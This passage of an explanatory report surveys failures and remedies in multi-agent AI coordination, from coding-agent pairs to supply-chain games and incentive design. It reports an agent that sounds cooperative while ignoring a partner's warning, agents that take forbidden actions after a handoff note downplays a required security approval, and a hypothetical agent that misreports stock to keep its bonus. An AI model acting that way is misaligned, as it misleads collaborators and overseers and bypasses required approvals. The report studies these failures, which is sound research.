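A more practical explanation may be enough for some failures. If agent B relies on a function that agent A has promised to write, B's code won't run in B's workspace because the function isn't there yet. B can make its tests pass by writing a second version of the function. Something like this happened in a run where A was adding a data type for a kind of identification number. A warned B that adding it too would cause a merge conflict. B answered that it would add the complete section, including A's type. B's version survived the merge, but it left out the curly brackets that A's tests required.

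Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected agents that could "speak English" to coordinate more closely. But the agents' fluency often masked their failures, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). B's reply, for example, sounds cooperative and acknowledges every part of the warning that B is about to ignore.

### What successful pairs did

Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs. The difference was significant in seven of eight difficulty groups, so easier tasks don't seem to account for it. Pairs sent about two plans for every question in runs without conflicts, and 1.3 in runs with them. Khatua and colleagues interpret questions as a sign that a pair is already in trouble.

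Successful pairs were also more specific, mentioning line numbers 32.6 times on average, compared with 22.5 for the others. In the best examples, agents divided a file into exact line ranges, or one agent proposed two complete plans and the other chose one. Both agents also confirmed the division, so neither had to guess whether the other had accepted it.

These behaviours were rare and were not randomly assigned, and an agent that plans well may also code well. The figures on early plans also measure merge conflicts, which pairs could avoid and still fail.

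A later experiment gives better evidence that knowing the partner's task helps. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents separate requests from developers who might not know about each other. In some tasks, the requests needed changes to the same piece of code, as when one developer wants sorting to ignore capital letters and another wants an option to sort in descending order. In others, the two parts had to exchange data in a shared format. The researchers deliberately kept only hard cases, in which simply combining or using separate solutions would fail.

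| Claude Opus 4.8 | Requests that change the same code | Parts that must work together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents that also see each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Messages alone made little difference, but agents that also received the exact text of each other's request did almost as well as a single agent. Their prompt also told them to solve both problems together, so the extra information may not account for all of the improvement. Where requests changed the same code, the cost was 2.7 times that of a single agent.

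Agents that saw both requests named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of the conversations about such requests. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of conversations, however, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, which is sensible for two small requests but gives up the benefit of having two agents.

The agents that Mediratta and colleagues studied had better conversations than those in Khatua and colleagues' study. Most conversations addressed the relevant code, and more than half reached a concrete agreement. But the agents had to check for messages themselves, and they did so mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and fewer than a quarter reached the other agent before its first edit. Some pairs that agreed on a correct design still failed because each agent left the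 merging to the other, or because they wrote the same code with different variable names or quotation marks.

### Newer models and shared versions of the code

Later models do much better on the original benchmark, but pairs can still solve fewer tasks than single agents. *Relic* (2026), a paper on a system for organising agents, reports that a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, while an ordinary pair solved 13. The relative loss was about the same for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

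In May, the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5 from a changed design that let agents use Git to fetch each other's code while they worked. Pairs solved 51% of tasks and single agents 56%, a difference that chance could explain. When a lead agent combined both features, the rate rose to 61% or 62%, depending on the setup.

Only 13% of the pairs with shared code produced different changes that merged cleanly. In another 32%, the agents submitted identical changes. In the remaining 56%, the changes conflicted, and the benchmark then tested only the first agent's version. Since 51% of pairs passed, at least three quarters of the successes must have come from a single agent's copy that already contained both features. That agent had either fetched its partner's work or written both parts itself.

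Fetching code also caused a new kind of failure. Some pairs copied from each other until both had the same feature and neither had the other feature. In 72% of failures, the combined code didn't apply properly or couldn't start, so it failed before tests could check its output.

Dividing the work saved little time. The median task took 3 minutes 26 seconds for a pair and 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent, and the single agents ran on busier machines. The features were only about 50 lines each, so there wasn't much work to divide. A larger project might let a pair save more time, but it could also have more places where the parts have to fit.

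These results suggest that forced isolation was a major reason for the large gap in the original experiment. Real programmers rarely work without any view of each other's changes. But the May results also came from a newer model and a different program for running the agents, so they don't measure the effect of shared code alone. Khatua and colleagues had tested only one such program, OpenHands. In a smaller comparison with GPT-5.5, single agents scored 54% and 56% in two such programs, but pairs with shared code scored 50% in one and 42% in the other. With about 50 tasks each, the difference between the pairs' scores may be due to chance.

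Some of the benchmark's tasks may also be faulty. *Relic* excluded 183 of the 652 pairs of features as broken. On the remaining 469, pairs of agents with shared code scored 59.1%, and *Relic*'s own two-agent system scored 79.1%. Scores from before and after this exclusion aren't comparable.

How a program is divided among agents also affects whether its parts fit. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) reports that giving agents separate files led them to write incompatible connections between those files. The agents had to redo work, so this approach cost 44% more than a single sequence of steps, and it improved the pass rate by less than one percentage point. A method that kept closely related files together raised the pass rate from 56.8% to 68.1% and took 45% less time.

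Khatua and colleagues expect training to help more than prompting, and want developers to reward models for coordinating well. The evidence so far is indirect. *CoRe-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a planning agent whose plans other agents turn into code. The benefit of working together rose during training for three small Qwen models. But writing a plan for other agents is a different job from changing the same program alongside an equal. The CooperBench team has also released *cooperator-qwen35-35b-a3b-sft*, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that it trained further.

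## What happens when work passes down a line of agents?

In many processes, the agents work in sequence, and each sees mainly what the previous one hands over. Supply chains are the best-studied example. A shop orders lamps from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory. The factory doesn't see what customers buy, so it has to use the distributor's orders to guess how many lamps people want. Those orders already reflect the guesses of the shop, the wholesaler and the distributor.

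Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang argue in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) that such orders can mislead the companies that receive them. Orders may vary more than sales, and the distortion tends to grow at each step away from the customer. Executives at Procter & Gamble named this the bullwhip effect, according to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. The executives had noticed that families bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

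Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang name four causes:

- **Forecasting.** A company takes a rise in orders as a sign of higher demand to come, and orders extra.
- **Rationing.** When a supplier shares out a scarce product according to the size of each order, buyers ask for more than they need.
- **Batching.** A company that orders once a month sends one large order and then nothing for weeks.
- **Price changes.** Buyers stock up during a promotion and then stop buying.

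Rationing causes trouble because buyers compete with each other. Forecasting can cause the effect even when everyone in the chain wants the same outcome.

The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, tests that case. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much beer to order. They pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. They can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers want, and shipments typically take two weeks. Their shared goal is to minimize the chain's total cost.

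In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman found that players' results differed systematically from optimal play. A simple rule, in which players start from an anchor and adjust it, explained their orders well. Players also misjudged the delayed effects of their decisions, tending not to count all the beer they had ordered but not yet received. A player who runs short may therefore order more every week until it all arrives at once.

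In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) found that the bullwhip effect remained even after they removed the four causes named by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang and told every player how likely each level of customer demand was.

### How much each step adds

In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much forecasting alone contributes to the bullwhip effect. In the simplest version of their model, demand in each period is independent of the last. A shop forecasts demand by averaging it over the last p periods. It then orders enough to keep L periods of forecast demand in stock or on the way, where L is the lead time (the delay before an order arrives).

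Suppose that p is 5, L is 1, and customers buy five more lamps than usual this week. The shop has to replace those five. Its average also rises by one, which raises its target stock by one, so it orders six extra lamps. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the shop orders one fewer than usual. Each order therefore equals 1.2 times the latest demand minus 0.2 times the demand five weeks earlier. Its variance is 1.2² + 0.2² = 1.48 times that of customer demand. The general result is:

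Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The two sides are equal for the simple rule above. Orders vary more if the shop also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecasting errors.

In their chapter, Chen and colleagues extend this to a chain. If each stage sees only the orders it receives, the stages' lower bounds multiply. If every stage sees customer demand and forecasts from it, L in the formula is instead the total lead time up to and including that stage. The table gives the variance of each stage's orders relative to customer demand, for p = 5 and a lead time of one at every stage.

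| Stage | Sees only incoming orders | Sees customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | at least 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Wholesaler | at least 2.19 | 2.12 |
| Distributor | at least 3.24 | 2.92 |
| Factory | at least 4.80 | 3.88 |

Sharing demand data reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Every stage still changes its target when the shared forecast changes, and it adds that change to those made by the stages before it and passes them on. Sharing helps more when delays are longer. With a lead time of three at every stage, the factory's figure is at least 72.7 without shared data and 17.3 with it.

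The 4.80 is a lower bound. Following the simple rule through all four stages gives about 6.3. If the companies shared no data and averaged demand over ten weeks instead of five, the figure would be about 2.4, lower than with sharing and a five-week average, but their forecasts would take longer to catch up when demand really changed. A designer who looks only at what agents can see may miss the gain from making each agent react less to its latest input.

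### Language models in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the four players with language models. Customers wanted four units a week at first and then eight, and each game lasted 25 weeks. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students in 12 Georgia Tech classes.

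| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, as share of average | Change in cost when agents see current demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% | −18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% | −25% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% | −7% |

Without any help, GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33% lower than the student teams did, and Qwen-3 4B incurred costs 77% lower. The comparison is approximate because the two percentages imply different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900. Older models such as GPT-4o mini incurred roughly twice the students' costs.

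Seeing current customer demand helped every model, as the theory predicts, but more data did not always help. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Data on stock and on shipments in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The agents evidently didn't make the best use of the extra information.

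The results also varied widely between identical games. When customers ordered four units every week, the retailer's orders differed little from run to run, but orders further up the chain differed much more. Long and colleagues call this growth in inconsistency the agent bullwhip. It persisted even when each agent sampled 10 or 100 answers and took the most common one. The researchers conclude that the models lack a stable ordering rule and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models, like people, fail to count everything they have already ordered, and a study in which negotiation between agents reduced the bullwhip effect.

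Such variation makes small experiments unreliable. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which has a language model run each company in a similar chain, reports that results vary enough between runs to reverse conclusions about which model is better. Even with 30 runs per model, the gap between GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 in the table could easily be due to chance, though Qwen's lead could not.

An experiment by Long and colleagues shows that the agents could have done much better, although the study doesn't compare them with optimal play. They trained a single Qwen-3 4B model on simulated games from all four positions, then had a copy play each position using only that position's local view. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest cost fell from 2,847 to 1,353. The untrained agents' average cost was therefore about two thirds higher than necessary with the same information and channels, which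 is a coordination failure in the strict sense.

When each position had a separate model trained on that position's own costs, the results were worse than with no training. The researchers conclude that agents need to learn from the costs of the whole system. But the jointly trained model they report results for, a single model that learned from all four positions, also used each agent's own costs, because that worked best. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning from individual costs caused the failure.

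### What a summary can hold

Language-model agents more often hand over text than orders for beer. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what that text can contain. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to messages between agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the first agent has in its context, and M a message it writes from C. Then:

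I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on any of four shelves. The warehouse record gives the shelf, which is two bits of information. If the stock agent's note gives only the aisle, and each aisle has two of the shelves, the note contains one bit about the shelf. However well the next agent reasons, it can't pick the right shelf from that note more than half the time. Any note it writes from that one can contain at most one bit about the shelf.

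By this argument, an agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly can do at least as well as a team that passes messages about the same material, because it could write the same messages to itself.

Dividing the work can still help, because the inequality doesn't account for the effort of using information. If a thousand lines of log fully determine why a payment failed, a one-line note giving the reason adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it saves the next agent a search that it might get wrong. Real models also use long or confusing contexts imperfectly. The next agent may also have another source of information. For example, if it can look at the shelves, it may learn more than the stock agent knew.

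In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) lists three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different information, an outside check such as a software test can reject their wrong answers, or the agents are different models that make different mistakes.

### One agent or a team on the same budget

Teams usually generate much more text than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to control for that. Tran and Kiela gave teams and single agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the word fragments a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Answering the questions required linking several facts about the world. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

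| Arrangement | Up to 1,000 tokens | Up to 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| A line of agents, each doing one step | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Agents doing separate subtasks in parallel | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Agents with different roles | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Two agents that debate | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With more tokens, three of the team designs nearly caught up with the single agent, but the line of agents stayed about four percentage points behind. The token limits only set a maximum, and in a closer analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the line used about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent. Teams did better than the single agent with a limit of 100 tokens, but neither arrangement produced useful reasoning at that level.

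Tran and Kiela also tested whether a line of agents does better when the context is hard to use. They replaced some of the context with random tokens and limited Qwen3 to 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the context, but the line was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead. A long context alone is therefore a weak reason to use a line of agents.

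Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found that many reported gains from teamwork depended on a weak comparison. A team beat a single answer from one model in 123 cases, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the model could answer several times, usually with a vote to choose the final answer. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than a single model that answered repeatedly or had the same budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't represent research on agent teams as a whole.

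Splitting information among agents gives them a reason to communicate, but they may not do it well enough to benefit. In the same paper, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, debated a hidden-profile task with four options. They were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and used about 23,600 tokens. One copy with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases.

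### Summaries of summaries

A line of agents often works from a running summary that each agent updates and passes on. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) measured what is lost this way, using 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as a machine whose lamps show how to set its dials. The designers could state all of a game's rules in a 300-character note. One model won 95.8% of its attempts with this note and 0.6% without it.

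A single agent played a game eight times, keeping its full history. In a chain of eight agents, each agent played once and passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight attempts, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four.

Two variations showed where the loss occurred. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier games, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. In the other variation, players still received only 300 characters, but the note's writer could read the complete record. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, although a weaker model benefited less. With gpt-6.1-sol, the notes contained 47% of the rules, compared with 24% in the ordinary chain.

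Most of the loss therefore came from repeatedly summarising summaries. A rule may become clear only after several games. An agent that sees a lamp blink once can't tell what the blink means and may leave it out of the note. The next agent then sees another blink but has nothing to compare it with. Telling agents to record evidence or keep a structured list of what they had confirmed and ruled out made little difference. More capable models still lost information, but in harder games. Liu recommends writing each summary of unfinished work from the original record, which is possible only if the system keeps that record and the writer can read it.

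The software around the agents can also cut information before any agent writes a summary, for example by shortening a tool's output to fit a limit. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) points out that these losses are systematic. If the software keeps only the start of a stock list, the same items at the end will go missing every time.

### Requirements that turn into remarks

A handoff note can mention a requirement but describe it so weakly that the next agent doesn't follow it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies office tasks in which a requirement blocks the next step. In one task, a company must not send a document to a supplier before a security review approves it. A reviewing agent correctly reports that approval is missing. The handoff note mentions this but calls the approval a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document.

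When the note stated the requirement directly, the next agent never took a forbidden action. The researchers then had models rewrite the information in ways that might weaken it:

| Handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 0% | 0% |
| Leaving the missing approval for the next agent to handle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
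| Fitting the requirement into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |

The rates also varied by model. Across all types of handoff, including direct statements, requirements were weaker or missing in 16.2% of cases for Qwen3.5-397B and 70.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking turned off.

These figures don't show how often the problem occurs in real work, because the researchers chose the kinds of rewriting to test. They also told the acting agent to obey explicit blocks but not caveats, so it took the forbidden actions partly because it was following its instructions with a misleading note.

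Sun and colleagues tested repairs on notes that led to forbidden actions in 81.2% of cases. Adding the missing condition, such as "security approval is required", reduced the rate only to 73.4%. Adding an explicit label that the action must stop reduced it to zero. In another test, they left the damaged notes alone and told the acting agent to check for authorization. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but a later agent that read the same notes without that instruction could make the same mistake.

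## How can an agent's own goal conflict with the goal of the process?

The agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward, so none of them can gain from a result that is worse for the others. In a game, each agent has its own reward, and the value of the process may differ from all of these rewards. An agent can then reduce that value by pursuing its own reward, even if it sees everything and makes no mistakes.

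Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Team theorists call a team's rules "person-by-person satisfactory" when they meet this condition.

### A bonus for every release

Suppose the lamp shop pays its warehouse agent a bonus of 1 for every lamp it releases, while the payment agent still tries to maximize the value of the process. The warehouse agent then releases a lamp for every order, whether the stock is good or bad. The payment agent's best option is to charge the card when the payment is good. In 64% of orders, both signals are good and the process earns 10. In 16%, the payment agent charges the card for a bad lamp and the process loses 10. In the remaining 20%, the warehouse agent acts alone and the process loses 4. The process therefore earns an average of 6.4 − 1.6 − 0.8 = 4.0 per order.

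If the payment agent can see the stock too, it charges the card only when both signals are good. The warehouse agent then acts alone in the other 36% of orders, so the average is 6.4 − 1.44 = 4.96.

| | Shared reward | Bonus for every release | Loss from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees only its own signal | 5.12 | 4.0 | 1.12 |
| Both agents see both signals | 6.4 | 4.96 | 1.44 |

Better information helps, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and it increases the loss from the bonus. The shop would do better with a shared reward and no messages (5.12) than with the bonus and full information (4.96).

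The figure of 4.96 is also correct only if the payment agent can inspect the stock record itself. Suppose it has to rely on the warehouse agent's reports, and the shop pays the bonus only for lamps that ship. The warehouse agent would lose its bonus if it reported bad stock, because the shipment would stop, so it gains by always reporting good stock. The payment agent then learns nothing from the reports, even though the channel between the agents works, and the figure falls back to 4.0.

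### Where separate goals come from

The bonus is a local performance measure and a proxy for the shop's actual goal, profitable sales. It is a fairly good proxy because releasing the lamp is the right choice whenever the stock is good, which is 80% of the time. All of the 1.12 loss comes from the other 20% of orders, which each lose an extra 5.6 on average. A shop that tested the bonus in a week without damaged stock would not notice the problem.

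An agent's goal can also conflict with the goal of the process when the agents have different owners. Heindel and Weber (2020), in *Incentive Alignment of Business Processes*, note that people within one organisation often have a reason to finish their part, such as loyalty, a bonus or job duties. A process that crosses several organisations can't rely on this. Their main example is Cisco's $2.5 billion write-off in April 2001, which they blame on participants' incentives being badly misaligned with the success of the supply chain.

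Training can also give agents separate goals by accident. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) considers systems in which several agents answer a question and a router picks one answer. Rewarding only the agent whose answer is picked can have this effect. Suppose the router picks agent 1 in 80% of cases. When both agents are right, agent 1 receives an average reward of 0.8, although the system would have done just as well without it. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 receives no reward, but it also receives no penalty for displacing a correct answer.

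Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains each agent to maximise its own expected reward from being picked, including reward it takes from its competitors. In eight small systems where they could calculate everything exactly, the rule always produced a worse result than a shared reward did. Their measurements on language models were too noisy to confirm the bias.

### How much selfish choices can cost

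When agents want to minimize their waiting time, the price of anarchy is the total wait in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total wait a central planner could achieve. Suppose 100 agents each need approval for an order. A manual desk always takes 60 minutes. At an automatic desk, each agent waits 0.6 minutes multiplied by the number of agents using it, so it is never slower than the manual desk. If every agent chooses the automatic desk, they all wait 60 minutes, and none can do better by switching.

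A planner would send half the agents to each desk. Those at the manual desk would still wait 60 minutes, but the others would wait only 30, so the average would be 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. The planner's solution isn't stable, because any agent at the manual desk could switch desks and wait about 31 minutes. Telling the agents more about the queues wouldn't help, since they already know everything relevant.

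The economist Arthur Pigou described a version of this example with two roads in 1920. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio can't exceed 4/3 in any network where delays grow linearly with traffic, but has no upper limit in general. If the automatic desk's delay grew with the tenth power of the number of users, still reaching 60 minutes at 100 users, the ratio would be about 3.5.

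A poor equilibrium doesn't always mean that goals conflict: in the order example, both agents may always hold even when they share one reward.

### A traveller who chooses the judge

De Giacomo and colleagues used a travel-expense process to develop their theory of agents with separate goals. A traveller submits a claim and marks the trip as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing trips and can approve the claim, reject it or send it back. A manager approves or rejects claims for internal trips.

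The traveller wants approval. The handler wants to approve well-documented claims and reject or return the rest. The manager only has to reach a decision, because the company trusts the manager's judgment. The process doesn't verify how the traveller labels the trip, so the traveller in effect chooses who judges the claim.

A strategy specifies what an agent does next after any possible history of the process. It enforces the agent's goal if it achieves that goal whatever happens in the environment and whatever the other agents do, as long as they behave as the agent assumes. Often no such strategy exists. The agent can then use a best-effort strategy, which always exists. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in all the same cases and in at least one more.

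The theory covers three settings. In the first, a central controller chooses everyone's strategy so that all the agents achieve their goals, if possible. In one solution, the traveller sends well-documented claims to the handler, who approves them, and poorly documented claims to the manager, who approves everything. All three agents achieve their goals, but the company pays claims that lack proper documents. Central control doesn't protect the company because none of the three goals includes what the company wants. De Giacomo and colleagues also describe how to check whether every run that the allowed strategies can produce meets an additional requirement. A company could use this check to rule out such payments.

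In the second setting, each agent chooses its own strategy using explicit assumptions about the others. If the traveller assumes that the manager rejects everything and that the handler approves good documents and returns poor ones, the traveller should always choose the customer-facing route. This guarantees approval only if the documents are eventually good, since the handler could otherwise return the claim forever.

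In the third setting, the implicit assumptions are that each agent makes its best effort and expects the others to do the same. The traveller again sends well-documented claims to the handler, who is responsible for checking documents, and poorly documented ones to the manager. The traveller keeps poorly documented claims from the handler because a best-effort handler has no reason to return such a claim when rejecting it would achieve the handler's goal just as well.

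This setting has a single largest solution, which leaves every agent as much freedom as possible. If the agents instead insist on strategies that enforce their goals, there may be many solutions or none, and giving one agent more freedom may leave another with less. De Giacomo and colleagues leave open how to divide that freedom fairly.

### What full information hides

Finding strategies is 2EXPTIME-complete in all three settings. 2EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Here n depends on the length of the formulas that describe the process, the goals and any explicit assumptions. For n = 5, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ is about 4 billion, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that these are worst cases, and that programs for a closely related problem in the same class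 work well in practice.

The problem is already hard when one controller makes every decision, and dividing the decisions among separate agents doesn't move it into a harder complexity class. Separate views can add much more difficulty, as in Pnueli and Rosner's problem, which becomes undecidable when two processes receive different information.

The theory of De Giacomo and colleagues avoids that difficulty by assuming that every agent sees the full history, so the manager would know how good the documents were. A real manager might see only a request marked "internal", and then couldn't follow a strategy that treats good and poor documents differently. If travellers behave as in the third setting, a clever manager could infer that any internal claim is poorly documented. Only agents with partial views need to make such inferences.

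The assumption also rules out conflicts over information. The theory excludes the case of the stock agent that doesn't mention a scratched lamp, because the other agents would already have seen the scratch. A designer of a real process would need a theory that allows both separate goals and separate views, and would have to expect it to be at least as hard as a theory that allows only one of them.

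### Making completion worthwhile

Heindel and Weber propose checking a process for bad incentives before anyone runs it. The designer adds each participant's costs or earnings for each task to the process diagram, which turns it into a game. The incentives are aligned if the game has an equilibrium in which every participant eventually makes a profit on average and the process can keep reaching completion.

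One example is an order that involves a customer, a supplier and a shipper. If the process runs only once, the customer has no reason to pay for goods already received, and the shipper has no reason to deliver once someone has paid the postage. An ordinary check of the diagram wouldn't reveal this, because it tests only whether the process can finish, not whether the participants have a reason to finish it.

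One solution is escrow, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. Another is repeated trade. Suppose a customer values each lamp at 50 and owes the shop 40 for one. Not paying saves the customer 40 once, but if the shop then refuses to serve that customer again, the customer loses a gain of 10 on every later order. Paying is therefore better only for a customer who expects to place more than four further orders.

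Heindel and Weber's test shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the participants may still end up in a bad one. The test handles only one order at a time, and the designer has to know what every task is worth to every participant. It also assumes that all participants can see the state of the process and one another's actions. Heindel and Weber consider this assumption suitable for a single organisation or a process recorded on a blockchain. They had not built a tool to carry out the test.

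### Paying each agent for what it adds

A designer who controls the agents' rewards can try to remove the conflict directly. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, distinguish each agent's private utility from the world utility G, which rates the whole system. One solution is a difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i taking a fixed default action)

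The second term doesn't depend on what agent i actually did, so any change in its behaviour that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount.

Suppose the default action in the order example is to hold, and the payment agent acts only on good payments. A warehouse agent with bad stock can expect −5.6 from releasing the lamp and 0 from holding, so it holds. With good stock, it can expect 10.4 from releasing, so it releases. The agents are then following the best joint policy again.

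Giving every agent G would align their goals just as well, but an agent in a large team can hardly tell how its own action affected G, because G also depends on everyone else. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 simple learning agents that each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a combined instrument. Agents that received G had difficulty learning. Those that received a difference reward did best when the subtracted term was an average over the agent's possible actions instead of a fixed default.

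Ben-Gal and Tong found a similar effect of team size with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. Rewards based on each agent's contribution gave no advantage over a shared reward with three agents, but did better in 24 of 30 paired comparisons with nine. But the router in the larger test picked answers at random, so none of the reward rules could create a conflict. The test shows only that a less noisy reward helps agents learn.

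Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents in which a "thinker" writes out reasoning and a "solver" gives the answer. A shared reward goes to the thinker even when the solver would have succeeded alone, which can encourage free-riding. They instead based the thinker's reward on the difference between the pair's result and the solver's result alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised the accuracy of four small models by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on one standard set of mathematics problems. Results on other sets were mixed, and one model's accuracy on one of them fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. The method also requires extra computation, and it can't measure the solver's contribution in the same way, because a pair without a solver gives no answer.

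Measuring an agent's contribution generally requires finding out what would have happened if it had acted differently. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit to language models, notes that this requires rerunning the environment or building a model of it. A shop can't easily repeat the sale of a lamp to see what the warehouse agent contributed.

Difference rewards don't remove bad equilibria either. If both agents always hold, a warehouse agent that starts releasing good lamps gets −4 each time. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that their method searches for a result that no single agent can improve, and that this may not be the best result.

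Difference rewards are better suited to training agents than to deciding how much to pay outside firms. When a good lamp ships and the payment is good, each agent's difference reward is 14, because the process earns 10 but would have lost 4 without that agent. If the two agents were outside firms and the shop paid them these rewards, it would owe 28 on an order worth 10.

### Contracts

Agents with different owners can sometimes change their incentives by agreement. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts that move reward from one agent to another depending on what they do. Its example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1, and if both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player is better off defecting whatever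 the other does, so both defect and each loses 2.

Now suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If only one defects, both end up losing 1.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and both players want to sign because each will lose 1 instead of 2.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish agents will maximise their total reward if one agent can propose any contract from a sufficiently rich set and the others can refuse it. This holds in every equilibrium where no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. The proof requires a fully observed game, since a contract can punish only a deviation that someone can detect. The guarantee also fails if several agents can make proposals. Even when it holds, the proposer may keep the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused.

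At the lamp shop, the owner could fine the warehouse agent whenever a customer receives a bad lamp. The agent earns 1 for releasing a bad lamp, but the lamp reaches a customer only if the payment agent charges the card, which happens in 80% of cases. To deter the agent, the fine must therefore exceed 1.25. If only half of the customers who receive a bad lamp complain, it must exceed 2.5. The less the owner can observe, the larger the fine has to be, and if nobody reports bad lamps, no fine will deter the agent.

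### Contracts and mediators for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies by having language models play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual and collective interests conflict. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

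One remedy is a mediator that players can choose to let decide for them, and everyone knows in advance how it will act. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who refuses to delegate then can't exploit one who does.

Each model proposed a design for the mediator or contract, and the players then voted on the proposals. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well gradually replace the others.

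| Remedy | Equal mix of the six models | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their past actions shown | 32% | not tested |
| New partners, with their past partners' actions shown too | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

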